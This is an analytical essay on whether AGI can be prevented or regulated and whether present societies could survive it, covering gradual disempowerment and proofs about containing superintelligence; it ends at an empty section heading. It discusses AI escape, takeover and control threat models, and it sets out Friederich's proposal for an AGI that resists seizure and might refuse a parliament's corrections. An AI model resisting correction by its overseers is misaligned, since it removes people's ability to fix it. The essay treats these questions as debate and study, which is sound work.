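# Can AGI coexist with today's human societies, and can regulation prevent it or only change how it is built?

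## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several large companies are trying to build one. Researchers, developers and governments disagree about whether any law could stop them and whether the attempt would do good or harm. The industry itself is divided. When Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2026 for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, the rival developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

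Some people argue that nobody can prevent AGI and that trying makes matters worse. Because so many companies and countries could build it, they say, rules that hold back careful developers only leave the work to careless ones. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, made this argument concisely in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. Testing it requires a few terms that people on all sides use loosely.

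### The terms

Authors disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the threshold at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is much lower than the level of skilled humans on nearly all of them. Two people can therefore agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

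A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. AlphaGo does not qualify because it outplays every human at only one board game.

An agentic system pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world with little supervision. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and then waits, a program told to build an app is agentic if it writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that, by late 2025, Anthropic said its model Claude could work like this for more than 30 hours and produce a whole workplace-chat app with no human stepping in.

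Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work. AI may take over this work gradually. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that its best guess attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Human researchers still run the process, so METR is describing faster human research, which is some way short of recursive self-improvement.

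A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. There are few frontier developers, and they keep overtaking one another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index that both companies cite.

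Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Many laws use it as a threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation and investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, which together give the roughly fourfold annual growth of the largest training runs. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance to about a third each year. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Better algorithms make a fixed legal threshold less effective, because the same abilities take less compute to reach. If that trend held for four years, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or 1.2 × 10²⁴, and would drop far below a fixed threshold with its abilities unchanged.

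An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. The three American companies kept their November flagships closed, but PYMNTS notes that Baidu published the weights of a new model. Publication is very hard to undo. This matters to Bach, who speculated in 2023 that someone might reach AGI by connecting a hundred copies of a language model whose weights were already in circulation.

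In late 2026, AI is strongest where a computer can check the result and weaker where the work takes judgment. The recent feats that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers open-ended work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI manages far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply,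 and that the gap is growing.

### Bach's case

Bach's host on The Inside View wanted more time for safety work but conceded that "you cannot prevent AI". Bach agreed that AGI was "pretty much certain" to come. He said people can change who builds it and how. It might emerge amid a fight between rivals, or among people who understand what it is doing and can integrate it with their own activities.

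He was certain because he thought AGI would be so useful, and a rival's AGI so threatening, that every major player has a reason to try to build it. He pointed to the nuclear powers, which kept other countries from getting the bomb but never held back from building it themselves. American rules that made language models expensive to build would not stop anyone in Russia or Iran, he said, and a hedge fund would be stupid not to try. He said that he and his host could give up building AI or make their own AI safe, but they could not do either on behalf of the whole planet.

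Bach considered what a serious ban would require. Governments would have to scale AI back below its 2023 level and perhaps limit the size of GPUs, the processors on which developers train models. He doubted that even this would work. Current training methods waste data and computation, so a ban on large models could push researchers toward more efficient designs, which might be more dangerous.

Bach was more moderate on regulation than people who cite this sort of argument tend to be. He objected to present regulation because he thought its incentives were wrong, so it would stop useful AI and leave dangerous AI alone. He accepted that rules can improve a technology once people can point to problems that have already appeared. He first compared AI to cars, which are dangerous, but he argued that slowing down research and experiments would have made them arrive later and be worse, without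 making them safe. He made the same point about the internet. Laws against child pornography online followed the harm and now limit it fairly well without abolishing it. But if an agency modeled on the US drug regulator had vetted every new platform in advance, at a cost of millions or even a billion dollars, he argued that very few people could have started one and the internet would have been useless. Asked what he would do as president, Bach said he would make every new law name a measurable benefit and lapse automatically if the benefit failed to appear within a set time.

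Bach's comparisons support his argument less than he wants. Car makers and legislators could learn from crashes because society survived each one and could write new rules. An AGI that escaped control, or that gave one group lasting power over everyone else, might not leave society able to correct the mistake. In that case, waiting for the problem to appear would be a poor method. Bach partly concedes this. He said AI could be the first technology that turns out badly on balance, though he would find that somewhat surprising.

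### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI is feasible, and many parties want it.
2. No authority can stop them all for long.
3. Rules bind the careful more than the careless.
4. When rules hold back the careful, the careless build AGI.
5. Who builds it, and how, decides whether present societies survive it.

Conclusion: governments should regulate the manner of building, or leave it alone.

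Few people in the dispute deny that many parties want AGI. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose view appears in The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), sees two arms races at once, one among a small number of companies and one between the United States and China. The essay *Keep the Future Human*, which warns against building AGI soon, describes a few massive private companies racing each other with little oversight. But both sources describe only a few companies, and wanting AGI is different from being able to build it. If only five firms can do the work, an authority has only five firms to monitor. Bach's host raised this point in 2023, saying that training runs already cost around $100 million and that the know-how was in the top laboratories. Bach replied that $100 million is the budget of a big film and that investors would gladly pay it.

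Falling computing costs support Bach's argument. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. Training the first AGI is different from running an existing model, but its cost is falling too. An authority might well stop everyone who can build AGI today, but more people will be able to build it as costs fall, which is why premise 2 needs the words "for long".

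The argument depends most on premise 2. If an agreement covered every capable party and its members enforced it, no careless builder would be left outside it, and premises 3 and 4 would not apply. Ferguson considers the same two races and concludes that competition among companies cannot be controlled without a US–China agreement. Bach concludes from the incentives that nobody will keep such an agreement.

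Premise 3 does not distinguish between breaking a rule and avoiding it by working where it does not apply. Inspectors can catch a developer who breaks a rule at home, but only another government can enforce rules on a laboratory abroad. The European form of the worry is about laboratories abroad. Social Europe's *The global AI race* reports the fear that strict rules will turn the EU into an AI backwater while the United States and China, less troubled by ethical guidelines, leap ahead. It replies that markets do too little about harmful side-effects, and that the world has so far had too much market and too little regulation. That is a fair reply to someone worried about European growth, but it does not address the concern that the work will go to people who take fewer precautions.

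The premises also do not fully support the conclusion. Rules about how AGI is built, such as compulsory safety tests, bind careful developers more than careless ones, for the same reasons a halt does. Anyone who accepts premise 3 and still wants such rules has to explain why a careful developer would lose less ground under them than under a halt. One ready explanation is that a test takes some of a developer's time, while a ban takes the developer out of the field altogether. But that is a claim about how much ground is lost, and none of the five premises contains it. Without it, the argument supports leaving AGI development unregulated.

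Premise 5 is more demanding than Bach's position, which does not require present societies to survive. He expects people to share the planet with minds smarter and more conscious than they are, and he told his host that even in the best case humanity gradually turns into something that people today would no longer care about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) comes closer to the premise as stated. He writes that with a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously", and he calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

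### Prevention, delay, displacement and reshaping

"Regulation will not work" can mean several things, because a rule on AI can have at least four different effects.

Prevention keeps AGI from existing anywhere for as long as the rule is in force. Bach illustrates this with the novel *Neuromancer*, in which a "Turing police" stops AIs from bootstrapping themselves into full self-awareness and agency, until one of them outwits it. Delay makes AGI arrive later than it otherwise would. Bach's host was describing delay when he suggested that younger people, who have plenty of time ahead of them, might accept waiting thirty or forty years.

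Displacement moves development from regulated parties to others, or from open settings to secret ones. This would happen if American rules stopped a company in California while a laboratory in Russia continued. Reshaping changes who builds AGI, how carefully they build it and who supervises them, but doesn't stop its development. Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees, is an example of reshaping.

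The argument often shifts between prevention, delay and displacement. When Bach calls AGI nearly certain, he is denying that it can be prevented. When he says that slower research would have given the world cars "later and worse", he grants that rules can delay a technology but denies that the delay helps. His remark about Russia and Iran concerns displacement. These claims need separate evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false. A treaty that collapses after fifteen years has failed to prevent AGI but has still delayed it by fifteen years. Rules can also displace some projects and still slow the whole field if the people who take over are far enough behind. The host guessed in 2023 that the leading companies were two or three years ahead of the laggards, and he wanted them to use that time to work on safety.

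Bach would say that delaying AGI does more harm than good. He asked his host whether anything had ever got better because people delayed it. He doubts that technological civilisation can sustain itself for many more decades, and thinks that another slump in AI research might end humanity's last chance to build AGI. He still held this view in 2025, when Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* reported that failing to build AI frightened him more than building it. His argument is about how fragile the present world is and doesn't depend on the five premises, so one can think that AGI can't be prevented and still find Bach too pessimistic about civilisation.

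### When careful building matters

Premise 4 describes a loss only if the careful developers would have built something better than the careless ones. At a minimum, they would have to achieve intent alignment, meaning that their AI system tries to do what its operator wants. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that nobody currently knows how to make AGI behave as its developers intend. An essay in Scientific American goes further and claims, based on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that the control problem has no solution.

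If the essay is right, careful developers will cause the same disaster as careless ones. Displacement then changes little except where the disaster starts, and the only rules worth discussing are those that prevent or delay development. If instead alignment is so easy that any developer achieves it without trying, careless developers are no worse at it than careful ones, though they may still let criminals misuse what they build. The displacement argument therefore requires that care works but is burdensome enough that some developers will skip it. Amodei holds this middle position. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the risks can become very small with the right choices.

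Bengio's claim is about present knowledge, so premise 4 could still hold once somebody has worked out what careful building involves. Until then, his claim mostly favours delay, which would give people time to find out. How much harm displacement does depends on what careful developers can achieve, so the question of alignment comes before the question of who would take over the work.

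## What it would mean for AGI to leave current societies in existence

If careful developers achieve intent alignment, whether present societies would survive still depends on what people mean by survival. The same outcome can be a success by one definition and a disaster by another.

### What is supposed to continue

Some people care mainly about the human species, which would survive even if only a few thousand people lived on in a reserve. Others care about the people alive now, who might have long and comfortable lives under machine rule. Others want to keep institutions, such as states, elections, courts and economies that need human work. Still others care most about whether people can decide their future together and change course if they don't like it.

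Current societies continue to exist if their people survive and keep their institutions and their say over their own future. They can still change, since otherwise giving women the vote would count as the end of a society. The survival of institutions alone is weak evidence that a society has continued, because an institution can lose its power and still exist. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no influence over how much people pay or where the money goes.

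A culture can also thrive while its members have little power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of them make more elaborate traditional art, spread their knowledge more widely and build ties between tribes, but they remain marginal within the states they live in.

It is hard to tell when a society has lost its say over its own affairs, because everyone delegates some decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that this has happened only when people can no longer, in practice, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and have permanently lost any realistic way of regaining that ability. Dependence on machines or a temporary loss of control is not enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might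 keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A society could therefore continue even if none of its members could supervise the machines in detail, as long as they could still change the role machines play in their lives.

### Why alignment is not enough

An intent-aligned AI system tries to do what its operator wants, even if the operator wants to rob a bank. Intent alignment can therefore fall well short of alignment with human values, which would require the system to act on what people in general care about. Nobody has settled whose values count or how to weigh them when they conflict.

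Even a system that shared human values might not preserve a society. For example, an AI that valued health, comfort and fairness might provide all three without consulting anyone, so that people got much of what they want but decided nothing. Such a system arguably wouldn't share human values, since people also value governing themselves. But people often give up some self-government for comfort, so the system would have to decide how much of it to protect, and whether the society continued would depend on that decision.

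Even if each of a million AIs treated the person it was helping well, together they could still produce an economy that no one chose.

### The Industrial Revolution

Between 1750 and 1900, most of Britain's population moved to towns, and factories wiped out whole trades. But Parliament and the courts survived, and far more men could vote by the end of the period. This is a strong example of a society continuing through great upheaval, and people who are relaxed about AGI often cite it.

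Kulveit and colleagues think economies and states still needed people after industrialization for a reason that may not apply again. Industrial machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved into more complex work. Labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. States needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. An AI that can do nearly all cognitive work would leave people with far fewer jobs to move into.

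The record is also worse than the British case suggests. British society continued in 1900, but it owned the machines. Industrial weapons and transport helped European states conquer much of Africa and Asia. Many of the conquered peoples later regained their independence, but their loss of power lasted for generations.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. Unlike horses, people can vote, own property and organise. Much of the disagreement about AGI is over how far those advantages would protect people whose work nobody needed.

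### An obedient AGI with one owner

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues that a perfectly intent-aligned AGI owned by a single government would itself be a catastrophic risk, because it would give its operators far more power than any present technology does. They could use it as a weapon more versatile than a nuclear arsenal, or to set up a dictatorship that no rival, at home or abroad, could remove. A ruler might also hand over more and more decisions to the AGI for the sake of efficiency, until it held the power.

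Friederich admits that each of these scenarios is very speculative, but he claims that some catastrophic misuse is probable given enough time. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom between risks that come with a transition and risks that come with a lasting state of affairs. Misaligned AGI is mostly dangerous during the transition, and the danger falls away once developers know how to align it. Aligned AGI remains dangerous for as long as it exists, because its owners can change their minds and new owners can replace them. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of avoiding it for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

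A democracy could pass laws about who may use the AGI and for what. But laws constrain leaders today partly because soldiers and police officers can refuse illegal orders. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their security forces, and so cannot antagonise them too much. An AGI aligned with a leader would carry out illegal orders. Friederich compares it to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the rules that are supposed to bind it. He also doubts that several AGI owners would keep one another in check, because a hostile use of AGI, unlike a nuclear strike, could be covert and deniable.

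In this case humanity survives, most people may live well, and the legislature may even keep meeting, but the operator no longer has to listen to it. The society has lost its say even though intent alignment succeeded.

Friederich tentatively proposes that democracies, if they allow AGI at all, should consider building one that is not intent-aligned. He calls the arrangement symbiotic. The AGI would have its own goals, promote human welfare, respect people's rights, and resist anyone who tried to seize it. He thinks of it as a project that passes from one generation to the next, and compares it to academia, an energy system and a constitutional court.

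A court's mistakes can be corrected, since judges retire and legislatures can amend a constitution when they think a court has gone badly wrong. But an AGI that can refuse a would-be dictator can also refuse a parliament that wants to correct a flaw in it. Mohseni reaches a related result in a mathematical model of bargaining between humans and AI: the more likely people are to use their control to correct an AI, the more the AI has to care about them before it will accept that control. Friederich's proposal would protect a society from its own rulers, but the AGI's builders would have to get its goals nearly right before giving up the power to change them.

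### Faithful assistants and no need for human work

Suppose instead that no one has a monopoly on AI, everyone has access to it, and every system faithfully serves its user. The only other change is that nobody needs human work any more. Kulveit and colleagues developed their argument for this case.

They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence these systems by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The larger part, they think, is that these systems cannot run without people. A shop sells coffee to someone who has money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. A state looks after its citizens partly because it needs their taxes, their service as soldiers and officials, and their willingness to obey the law without constant force. People overlook how much this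 dependence protects them because every society so far has had it.

AI would then remove that dependence. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human analysts and soldiers falls behind its rivals. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. As wages disappear, the state comes to depend on taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which have less need to bargain with their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

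People also can't count on one system to repair another. If wages disappeared and the government paid everyone an income instead, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it. The state would then gain leverage over them just as it stopped needing them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

The result might be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Either could happen without any AI seeking power, through AI assistants faithfully following instructions such as a company owner's request to cut costs.

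Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, described such a company in a Harvard lecture in October 2026. OpenAI published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus*, which gives Ball's views rather than OpenAI's. In the company Ball describes, AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run manufacturing. If human managers only slow the business down, they have a strong reason to hand over control. Ball argues that once this happens across the world economy, markets may serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

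Mohseni's model shows how humans could lose leverage. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x. Without human help, the AI could produce a fraction θ of its full output. If humans cooperate, the AI is fully productive but keeps only 1 − x of the resources, so its output is proportional to 1 − x. If they don't, it has all the resources, but its output on the same scale is only θ. An AI that cares nothing for people will therefore give up less than 1 − θ for their cooperation.

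Mohseni sets human welfare at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources and s is the productivity of resources in human hands, which equals 1 before AI arrives. People therefore need a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were before AI. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them, and a bargain that benefits both sides is possible as long as θ is below 0.9, assuming that a tenth is also enough to sustain human labour and institutions. At θ = 0.95 the AI would give up less than a twentieth, so no such bargain exists.

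People might also have leverage because they can do damage. Even if the AI needed nothing from them, they could insist on their tenth if they could credibly threaten to destroy more than a tenth of its output. Mohseni expects this leverage to weaken too, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output. This is an assumption of the model, as is the claim that AI will need people less as it grows more capable.

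A faithful assistant is not itself a party to this bargain. Mohseni answers that the other party is then whoever controls the AI, and that what matters is how much those people care about everyone else. Friederich sees the same problem in a government with an obedient AGI, but here it arises through ordinary commerce.

Oil states provide the best historical evidence for the argument, and it is mixed. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were in place before it found oil. Today's democracies would also have their institutions in place before AGI. But Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse, police and govern, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost none of its people.

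### Objections and replies

The most thorough criticism comes from the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which disputes the economics. It accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that they will still own the capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems will push those wages down, and governments can tax whatever remains. AI advisers can manage people's investments, so people won't need to match AIs' abilities themselves.

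This is a good reply to the idea that money would flow away from humanity. It is less reassuring for the average person, since the essay concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much of the capital. Ownership also depends on a state that will enforce it. That is already true today, but a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. Most people would instead live entirely on investments or government payments, and would have no other way to support themselves if enforcement stopped.

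The same essay argues that gradual disempowerment would leave some people in charge. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If alignment works, they will have truthful AI advisers who can warn them before they lose control, and there are few enough of them to strike a deal. The essay guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

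Defenders of the argument answer that people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they command it, and that formal power can become ceremonial, as it did for British kings. That example supports them only in part, because the English monarchy lost its power through a civil war, a beheading and a revolution, not a gradual decline. Whichever side is right, present societies would not continue, because even if a few dozen people kept their say over the future, eight billion others would lose theirs.

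Another reply is political. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which deals with the legal liability of AI agents, says that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are some evidence for this view. Most of them do no paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and democratic governments treat them with great care. But they also have working children, and today's workers expect to be pensioners one day, so the workers a state needs have reasons to defend pensioners' interests. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while politicians increasingly rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Even if people keep the right to vote, it is disputed whether their votes would still have much influence.

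The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they include only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, the expectation of advanced AI could itself provoke mass movements and conflict well before the technology matures, and these might redirect or even reverse its development. He is right that Kulveit and colleagues give resistance a small role. But his account is a reason to think the future is harder to predict, not that it is safer. Resistance is also most effective while people can still hurt an economy by refusing to work.

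*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that societies can leave much of the problem until it appears, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and they will have powerful AI to help them. Mohseni instead advises people to secure binding commitments now, because they will have to negotiate from a weaker position later. Which advice is better depends on whether the warning signs appear before people lose their leverage, and they may not. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. In that case, voters would have to act against automation while it seemed to be giving them the best pay of their lives.

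### A society that hands over its decisions

A society might also give its decisions to AI because its citizens want to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI might be much better at running things. It suggests that adults, compared with a superintelligence, might be much like ten-year-olds, whom nobody lets make big decisions.

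Many democracies already let unelected central bankers set interest rates, but legislatures can change the law that gives the bankers their power. Delegation to AI would be similar if people could reverse it in practice as well as in law. They might be unable to, because no one remembered how to do the work or because the machines had written laws that no human could understand. Voters might also not choose a handover freely. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce a growing share of the news, art and conversation from which people get their opinions, so citizens might have learned to want the handover from the systems that would benefit. A permanent handover would also bind children who had no vote.

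A society has therefore kept its continuity, however much it delegates, as long as it can still reverse the decision to do so. If it cannot, it has chosen to give up its say over the future. Some people would call this a legitimate choice, but the society could not make another like it.

Ball objects even to a benevolent version. He thinks many people in the AI industry quietly assume that human primacy will end, which is the "silent consensus" of his title. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports that he bases humanity's claim to remain in charge on its having built civilisation. The magazine agrees with his conclusion but finds his argument thin, because he says so little about what people should use their primacy for.

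Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took up the same theme in an essay posted on X on 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory, that he had found with Claude. Wang took this as a sign that the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. His main complaint was that the industry treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve, which he called lazy thinking. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes his view that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the technology should give all humans more agency.

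Wang's essay thus separates safety from continuity more plainly than most heads of AI laboratories have. His proposals are weaker. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal notes that he doesn't say whether Meta is on it. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a follow-up in which he wrote that the path is not inevitable. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to spend most of their computing power on serving people and customers instead of on recursive self-improvement. That might slow the arrival of superintelligence, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment, which happens because AI serves its customers so well.

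### Whether present societies should continue

All of this assumes that present societies are worth keeping and could last if AI left them alone, but Bach disputes both assumptions. He told The Inside View that humanity is in "locust mode". As he understands it, locusts are normally harmless grasshoppers, but once enough of them start to breed and eat as fast as they can, the rest must do the same or lose out. The human population has grown from a few hundred million to several billion in a short time, and a country that chose to live more modestly would fall behind those that didn't. He thinks the world now changes faster than anyone can plan for. AGI might help by showing everyone how their decisions would affect the whole species.

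If Bach is right that present societies are doomed with or without AGI, forgoing AGI would not preserve them. But when his host asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die within fifty years from causes other than AI, Bach said he couldn't put a number on it. His case for pressing ahead depends on at least a rough estimate, because a civilisation with two centuries left would have time to spend thirty years learning to build AGI safely.

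Bach also thinks that AGI should not be aligned with people as they are, because he considers them short-lived, selfish and rather stupid. He thinks it should align itself with the best purpose a conscious agent can discover, and that locking the world into its present primitive state would be unethical. But societies can change and still continue to exist, so preserving them doesn't require locking them in. The disagreement between Bach and his critics is about whether people should decide which changes to make.

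The economist Robin Hanson regards AIs as humanity's descendants. Every generation has seen its children adopt values that it disliked, and he sees no reason to treat a drift towards AI values differently. As Mohseni summarises him, what matters is that humans and AIs accept a common law, under which people could live on the income from what they own, like retired parents. The comparison with children is weaker than it seems, because children mostly take over from parents who are dying anyway, while AIs might displace people in the middle of their lives. Mohseni also asks who would enforce the law once people had no leverage. Enforcement would have to come from an AI that cared about people or from a constraint built into the AIs, and either is a form of alignment.

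Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same picture of the future. He thinks AGI would replace people instead of empowering them, so societies that want to continue should not build it. He objects to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these, such as a program that designs drugs but can't run a company. If governments could enforce this limit, people would get many of the benefits of AI and remain in charge. The limit would not remove the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because enough specialised tools could take over most paid work. But tools that cannot act on their own still need people to decide what to do with them, and those people would keep some of the leverage that workers have now.

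## Whether a self-improving AGI can be kept to human purposes

Aguirre would keep people in charge by not building AGI. The other hopes for coexistence, including Friederich's AGI with goals of its own, depend on a system that keeps the purposes its builders gave it after it starts redesigning itself. Some researchers claim to have shown that this is impossible. If they are right, the displacement argument fails, because it assumes that careful development works.

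### A perfect test for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved that no program can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether running it would harm people. Their proof draws on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure gets this right for every program. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

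A perfect test for whether a program harms people would also solve the halting problem. Suppose we run any program in isolation, so that it can't hurt anyone, and then do something that certainly harms people if it finishes. The combined program is harmful if the original stops and harmless if it runs forever, so testing it for harm would reveal whether the original stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, as an ordinary computer with enough memory can. A guard that had to predict all its behaviour would need the perfect test, so they conclude that no algorithm can guarantee containment.

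The proof rules out a test that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out showing that a particular program is safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge raised this objection soon afterwards in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It drew an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can choose to write a program that they are able to analyse.

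One example that Alfonseca and colleagues give weakens their argument. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify it. When they wrote their paper, about 40 of the five-state programs still defied analysis. Although the general problem remains unsolvable and larger sizes are far harder, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of these programs in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

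Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have verified restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But a machine that fights epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the whole world, and they think nobody could restrict it enough to verify it. CSER answers that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs. People could follow any program with pencil and paper, but they mostly act for reasons that others can understand. CSER still expects complex AI systems to have unintended consequences and considers this a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that an approximate test might have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. Bridges and aircraft also carry some risk of failure, so the practical question is how small developers can make the error.

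In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no general test can establish whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and suggest building only AIs that don't need one. Developers would start from components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. The simplest version is a filter, in which a "judge" program checks each output of the model and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless default. As long as the model always finishes its computation, the combined system never produces an output that the judge rejects. The alternative, trying every possible input in advance, is impractical because a prompt of 100 characters takes up 800 bits, and there are 2⁸⁰⁰ such prompts, or nearly 10²⁴¹.

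The hard part is writing the judge, as Melo and colleagues admit in their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). Engineers have proved an operating system correct because they could state exactly what it should do. Nobody has stated exactly what is good for people, and the harm in an AGI's output may depend on what happens in the world weeks later. Melo and colleagues also warn that the guarantee covers one output at a time and can fail in agentic systems, where a programmer runs the model in a loop. They propose making the agent stop after a limited number of steps, which restricts what it can do on long tasks.

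Other claims that control is impossible depend on how much control is required. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as being able to predict everything the AI does and having it always meet safety requirements. Societies live with hospitals and armies even though nobody has that much control over either.

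Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine in an interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises. He says such control would require the most complex software ever written, with no bugs for a century or more. The comparison is loose, because perpetual motion would violate a law of physics while bug-free software would only be unprecedented, and most bugs are harmless. But he sets the bar so high because people can recover from a security breach but might not from a superintelligence that turned against them.

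### Tracking every effect

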